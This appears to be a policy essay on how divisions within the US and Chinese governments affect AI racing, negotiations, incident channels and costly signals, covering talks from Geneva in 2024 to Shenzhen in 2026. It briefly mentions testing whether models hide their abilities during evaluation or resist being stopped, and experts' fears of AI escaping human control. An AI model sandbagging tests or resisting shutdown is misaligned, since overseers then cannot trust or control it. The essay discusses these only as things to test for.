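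A split makes no difference to the race if all the agencies would make the same choice. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two equally capable states in a winner-take-all contest both race if losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good, and both pause if it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad. Two officials who put this ratio at 0.5 and 1.5 would therefore both race, even though their estimates differ by a factor of three, and two who put it at 10 and 30 would both pause.

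Splits also stop mattering when a leader reliably overrules the losing agency, because only the leader's ranking then counts. In the worked example, the safety-minded agency also wants to race if the rival is certain to, so how its government settles disputes doesn't affect the outcome.

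## What splits do to signals and agreements between the two governments

An agreement between the United States and China could make it safer for both countries to hold back on AI. But the officials who negotiate over AI seldom run the agencies that would have to comply with an agreement.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

The American political scientist Robert Putnam gave the best-known account of this problem in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). He described negotiation as a two-level game. At one level, negotiators from each country work out a tentative agreement. At the other, each has to win acceptance for it at home. Putnam called the second step ratification, by which he meant any decision at home that the agreement needs before it can take effect, not just a vote in a legislature. A country's win-set is all the agreements that its own side would accept, and a deal is possible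 only where the two win-sets overlap.

Suppose the two governments are negotiating how soon each must warn the other about a serious AI incident. The Americans want time to check the facts, and the Treasury would accept any deadline of 24 hours or longer. China wants fast warnings and would accept any deadline up to 60 hours. If they settle on the midpoint, the deadline is 42 hours. Now suppose the Pentagon must also consent and rejects any deadline under 48 hours. The range both sides accept shrinks to between 48 and 60 hours, and the midpoint moves to 54. The American negotiator gets a better deal because he can truthfully say that his colleagues will reject anything under 48 hours. But if the Pentagon insisted on at least 72 hours, there would be no deal, because China would accept no more than 60.

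A divided government may therefore bargain harder and still be less able to keep the agreements it makes. If the Treasury agreed to a 36-hour deadline for reporting incidents without asking the Pentagon, the Pentagon might simply report its incidents late. Putnam called this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it gains by doing so. The other country can seldom tell which has happened. Agencies that accept the agreement can also weaken it. If warnings have to pass through three offices and each office passes on 80% of those it receives, only about half (0.8³, or 51%) get through.

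Putnam also argued that a leader free from domestic pressure is in a weaker position abroad, because he has no one to blame for refusing a concession. Xi would find it hard to tell Trump that Chinese ministries won't let him agree. An American negotiator can point to Congress or a cabinet colleague. Press reports of quarrels within the government make that excuse believable, but they also make American promises less believable. For example, the Commerce Department's reported delay over Megaspeed gives Chinese officials reason to doubt that Trump's promises bind the department.

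Splits can also make an agreement easier. Putnam's main example is the 1978 Bonn summit, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to the world level. In his account, some officials in each government already wanted what the other government was asking for, and the deal helped them defeat their colleagues. Something similar could happen with pre-release testing. David Sacks objected to American reviews partly because Chinese models would soon have the same capabilities. A Chinese promise to test for those capabilities before release would help Sacks's opponents in Washington.

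### Geneva and Lima

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, with poorly matched delegations. China sent officials from five ministries and agencies and a party commission, while the United States, as far as Sheehan knows, sent officials only from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, which suggests that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with Washington. Neither list included the armed forces or an intelligence agency. No second round followed before President Biden left office.

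Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement was easy to accept at home because the agencies had to give up little. American policy already required a human in such decisions, no Chinese body was known to want a machine to make them, and the statement set up no inspections. It is therefore good evidence that leaders can agree on a narrow principle without much help from their bureaucracies, but it reveals little about whether they could agree on something an agency would resist.

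### AI joins the trade talks

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new AI dialogue rather than revive the Geneva format. Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, had reportedly helped Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set it up. The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry confirmed the dialogue was part of the trade consultations.

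The participants changed a great deal between 2024 and 2026. The names for Shenzhen come from UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, a Taiwanese report whose lists may be incomplete.

| Meeting | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | National Security Council, State, Commerce | MFA (lead), MOST, NDRC, CAC, MIIT, the party's foreign affairs commission |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Bessent (lead), Trade Representative Jamieson Greer | He Lifeng (lead) |
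| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump, Bessent, Greer, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, two White House aides, the ambassador | Xi, He Lifeng, Cai Qi, the foreign and finance ministers, a vice foreign minister, the head of the NDRC, two other party officials |

The Chinese side in Geneva included agencies that know a lot about AI, but few people who could commit the government. The main negotiators of 2026 have that power, but AI is a small part of their work.

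One advantage of the trade talks over Geneva is that a negotiator can exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs or minerals. But they also put the AI talks at risk whenever trade relations worsen. China threatened countermeasures in November over the American rule on remote access to chips, and the trade truce expires in January. If it collapses, the people responsible for warning each other about AI incidents will also be fighting over tariffs. Easier subjects may also crowd out AI. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thought both sides might prefer to start with farm trade because it would produce results sooner.

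### The September agreement and Bessent's speech

At their Washington summit in late September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The two governments described even this modest deal differently. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing replied that it "respects the US side's wording" and kept writing "artificial intelligence". The difference in name is harmless, but it means that one side may report an agreement when the other was only being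 polite.

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he wanted the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Trump had sounded less willing in September, when he told reporters that the United States was leading and that he was "not looking to open it up". The two positions are compatible if Bessent meant to share only testing methods, which need not reveal how to build a model. But a Chinese official who heard both men could not be sure how much Bessent was allowed to share.

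### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

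VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement. In Xinhua's official account, Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, but the account does not mention military decisions. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal limits on AI. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

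Bessent left the scope unclear. He said humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The wider version would bar a ship's defences from shooting down an incoming missile automatically, while the narrower one would allow a commander to approve an offensive and then let drones choose every target. The PLA and the Pentagon could both accept the narrower version without changing much.

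The two accounts may differ for several reasons. Xi may have agreed in conversation but not wanted a written commitment. Bessent may have mistaken Xi's general phrase about human control, which Chinese officials also use about civilian systems, for a specific promise. Or the Chinese side may have left the promise out of its account because the military had not cleared it, though no public evidence supports this. The phrase in the Chinese account is too broad to show which explanation is right. A statement from the Chinese defence ministry repeating Bessent's version would remove most of the doubt.

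Neither of UDN's lists includes a defence official. Because Trump and Xi command their armed forces, this absence matters less for the agreement itself than for what comes next. In June Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove barriers from its directive on autonomous weapons, and the Treasury has no say in how the Pentagon rewrites it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

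UDN reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, again as part of the trade consultations. No outcome appears to have become public by the end of the month.

### The matching problem

Even when both governments are willing to talk, they have to decide which agencies should talk to each other. Few American agencies have the same duties as a Chinese one, and each subject needs a different pair. Sheehan suggests a Chinese counterpart for most of the subjects below. The American units listed are the closest equivalents, judging by their duties.

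| Subject | Chinese body | Closest American unit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | CAC and the technical bodies under it | CAISI or the NSA | The CAC has little experience of technical talks with foreign officials |
| AI policy as a whole | NDRC | White House advisers | No public document defines the NDRC's role as coordinator |
| The long-term course of science | MOST | White House science office | MOST now has only an indirect role in AI rules |
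| Industrial uses and standards | MIIT | NIST | Its technical work supports rules that the CAC leads |
| International rules | MFA | State Department | The MFA cannot direct the CAC or the PLA |
| Military use | PLA | Pentagon | No known place in the AI dialogue |

Sheehan finds that the Chinese officials best placed to deal with Americans often lack power, and that powerful officials often lack the experience or desire to deal with them. CAC officials, for example, gain little from knowing foreigners because their agency answers to the party and works mainly on domestic content. The agency often met with American internet companies in the early 2010s, when they still hoped to enter China, but those meetings were negotiations over access to the Chinese market. The foreign ministry, by contrast, trains its officials to talk to foreigners but gives them little authority over domestic matters.

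Suspicion probably makes the problem worse. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials argue the new talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. They may be right, but a Chinese security official who reads this has a good reason to keep his best-informed colleagues out of the talks.

The rank of the official a government sends is an imperfect guide to how seriously it takes a meeting. China sent a vice-minister from the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) to the British AI summit in 2023 and a vice premier to the Paris summit in 2025. Sheehan notes that the higher rank may reflect a new emphasis on industry, but also that Chinese leaders thought the British had invited them at the last minute.

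Some incidents may not clearly belong to one agency. Suppose an AI-controlled Chinese naval drone rams an American ship. Officials could treat the collision as an AI incident and send the warning through the new channel, or treat it as a military incident and send the warning through the two armed forces. If each side chose a different route, both might wait for a message that had already arrived elsewhere. The Straits Times reports that the scope of the AI channel was still unclear at the time of the Shenzhen meeting.

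### What an agency and an association can exchange

Although CAISI is an agency and CnAISDA only an association, they could usefully compare definitions of an incident and methods for checking whether a model hides its abilities during a test and whether an AI agent stops when told to. None of this would need a promise from either government. CnAISDA could also pass questions to the members that test models.

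Neither body could promise that its government would delay a model or reveal a dangerous test result. CAISI also cannot hand over what companies show it in confidence. Some tests are themselves dangerous to share. For example, a good test of whether a model can break into a power station has to describe how someone might do it.

The American dispute over testing has probably reduced what Washington can offer Beijing, because the NSA, which spies on China, increasingly controls the practices Bessent is proposing to exchange.

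After the Shenzhen meeting, Abiri proposed in the Chinese news outlet Caixin that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before they release a system. China already imposes such a duty and could discuss changing it, but an American negotiator could not promise a compulsory test without a policy change that many of Trump's advisers oppose.

### Mistaking one faction for the state

When agencies disagree in public, foreigners have to guess which of them speaks for the government. The Commerce Department issued its November rule on remote access to chips just before the Shenzhen summit, while Bessent was preparing to talk about cooperation. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* notes that Bessent's own department had helped to write the rule. A Chinese analyst who didn't know this might have concluded that hardliners at Commerce were trying to spoil Bessent's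 diplomacy.

Bessent later played down his differences with Lutnick, saying that Trump's officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". An official would say this whether the government was united or only wanted to look united, so it does little to help a foreign reader tell which is true.

Americans can make the same mistake about China by relying on one source. On 28 September foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun stressed the central role of the United Nations in governing AI and said China was ready to continue its dialogue with the United States. An American who heard only Guo might expect Beijing to favour international rules on military AI, while one who read only PLA journals might expect it to reject any limit, but neither would know what Xi would sign.

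Companies' public statements add to the confusion. Chinese military researchers who see Google DeepMind as an arm of the American state might take a chief executive's boast about superintelligence as a statement of the US government's plans.

### Restraint that a rival would believe

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest) examines how the United States could show other countries that it will not use powerful AI to threaten their vital interests. Promises alone are weak evidence, because a government that planned to threaten those interests would make the same promises. An action is more convincing if a government with aggressive plans would lose too much by taking it.

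Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that Washington intends to hold back, and an American official then gives a speech promising restraint. The Chinese officials would expect such a speech 80% of the time if Washington intends to hold back and 60% of the time if it does not, because some US agency always favours cooperation. The speech therefore raises their estimate only to 57%. If Washington instead stopped work on a huge data centre and let foreigners check, their estimate would rise to 91%, because they would expect this 50% of the time from a government that intends to hold back and 5% of the time from one that does not. The halt is much stronger evidence, even though a sincere government would halt work less often than it would give a speech.

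*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) sorts costly signals about AI by when the government incurs the cost. Each kind has a different weakness when the government is divided.

| Kind of signal | When the government pays | Example | How a split could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | When it breaks a public promise | A public commitment to test models | Another agency contradicts the promise |
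| Sunk costs | At the start | Large testing facilities | Officials ignore what the testers find |
| Instalments | Over many years | Keeping account of the AI chips in data centres | The agency that runs the sites refuses access |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with some of it recovered later | Investment in models that people can interpret | The military goes on using other models |

Signals made in instalments, such as yearly inspections of data centres, seem best suited to a government whose agencies disagree. A single faction can give a speech or win a budget once, but inspections continue only if everyone who could stop them keeps consenting. That makes them hard to start, but if they continue after a cabinet reshuffle, a rival learns that more than one faction supports them.

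It also matters whether the agency making a promise is the one that gives something up. The State Department gives up nothing of its own when it promises that the armed forces will limit their use of AI. Beijing would learn more from a limit that the Pentagon wrote into its own directive and then obeyed during a war. Secret military systems would remain a problem, because outsiders cannot see what the Pentagon or the PLA has chosen not to build.

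### What the two countries' documents share

Two studies have looked for common ground in public texts from the US and China. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collected public statements by leading technical and policy figures in both countries. Experts on both sides worried about artificial general intelligence, AI that improves itself very quickly, and systems that escape human control. *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents in their original languages and found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including algorithmic transparency, system reliability and the value of consulting many groups.

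These findings are good evidence that the two countries share enough vocabulary for a conversation. They are weaker evidence that an agreement is possible, because both studies group their material by country. If half of the documents from each country mentioned loss of control, the two countries would look identical, even if all the Chinese mentions came from the CAC and all the American ones from AI companies. In that case, the PLA and the Pentagon might share no stated concern.

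Sorting the documents by agency would help but would need a much larger sample. Forty documents divided among five agencies in each country would leave only four per agency, and an agency may publish nothing about the danger it takes most seriously. Statements by individual experts are even harder to connect to an agency, since a professor who advises one ministry may have no influence on another.

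### Rivalry as the main obstacle

Many people who study the two countries would say that the governments agree on little because they distrust each other and want different things, and that bureaucracy is a minor problem. Trump said in September that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead. A government with no internal splits could hold that view and refuse to share anything important. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that strategic competition between the countries "cannot be easily changed".

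If rivalry is the main limit on agreements, the two governments would likely refuse to sign anything that affects the balance of power between them. If internal splits are the main limit, they would likely sign such agreements and then fail to carry them out. The record up to November 2026 fits rivalry better. Washington tightened chip controls days before a friendly summit, and the Chinese account of that summit does not mention chips. The agreements that do exist cover incident warnings and general principles, which do little to weaken either side's position.

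But few agreements are old enough to have failed in the second way. The incident channel was only two months old in November, and careful governments might need longer than that to agree on its rules. Splits may also explain some of the mistrust, since reversals like the one over the H20, whatever their cause, give Beijing reason to doubt the next American promise.

Zhu also warned against letting domestic politics hold the relationship hostage, so he evidently does not think rivalry explains everything. Sheehan is doubtful about bargains for another reason. He expects the most important AI safety steps to be domestic for now, with each government acting for its own reasons rather than because the other has promised to do the same. In that case, talks can still help the two governments share warnings and testing methods, which does not require either to trust the other to keep a promise.

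Contacts between the two governments now depend heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. The AI dialogue could become such an institution, but only if officials who understand the models join those who handle the trade talks.
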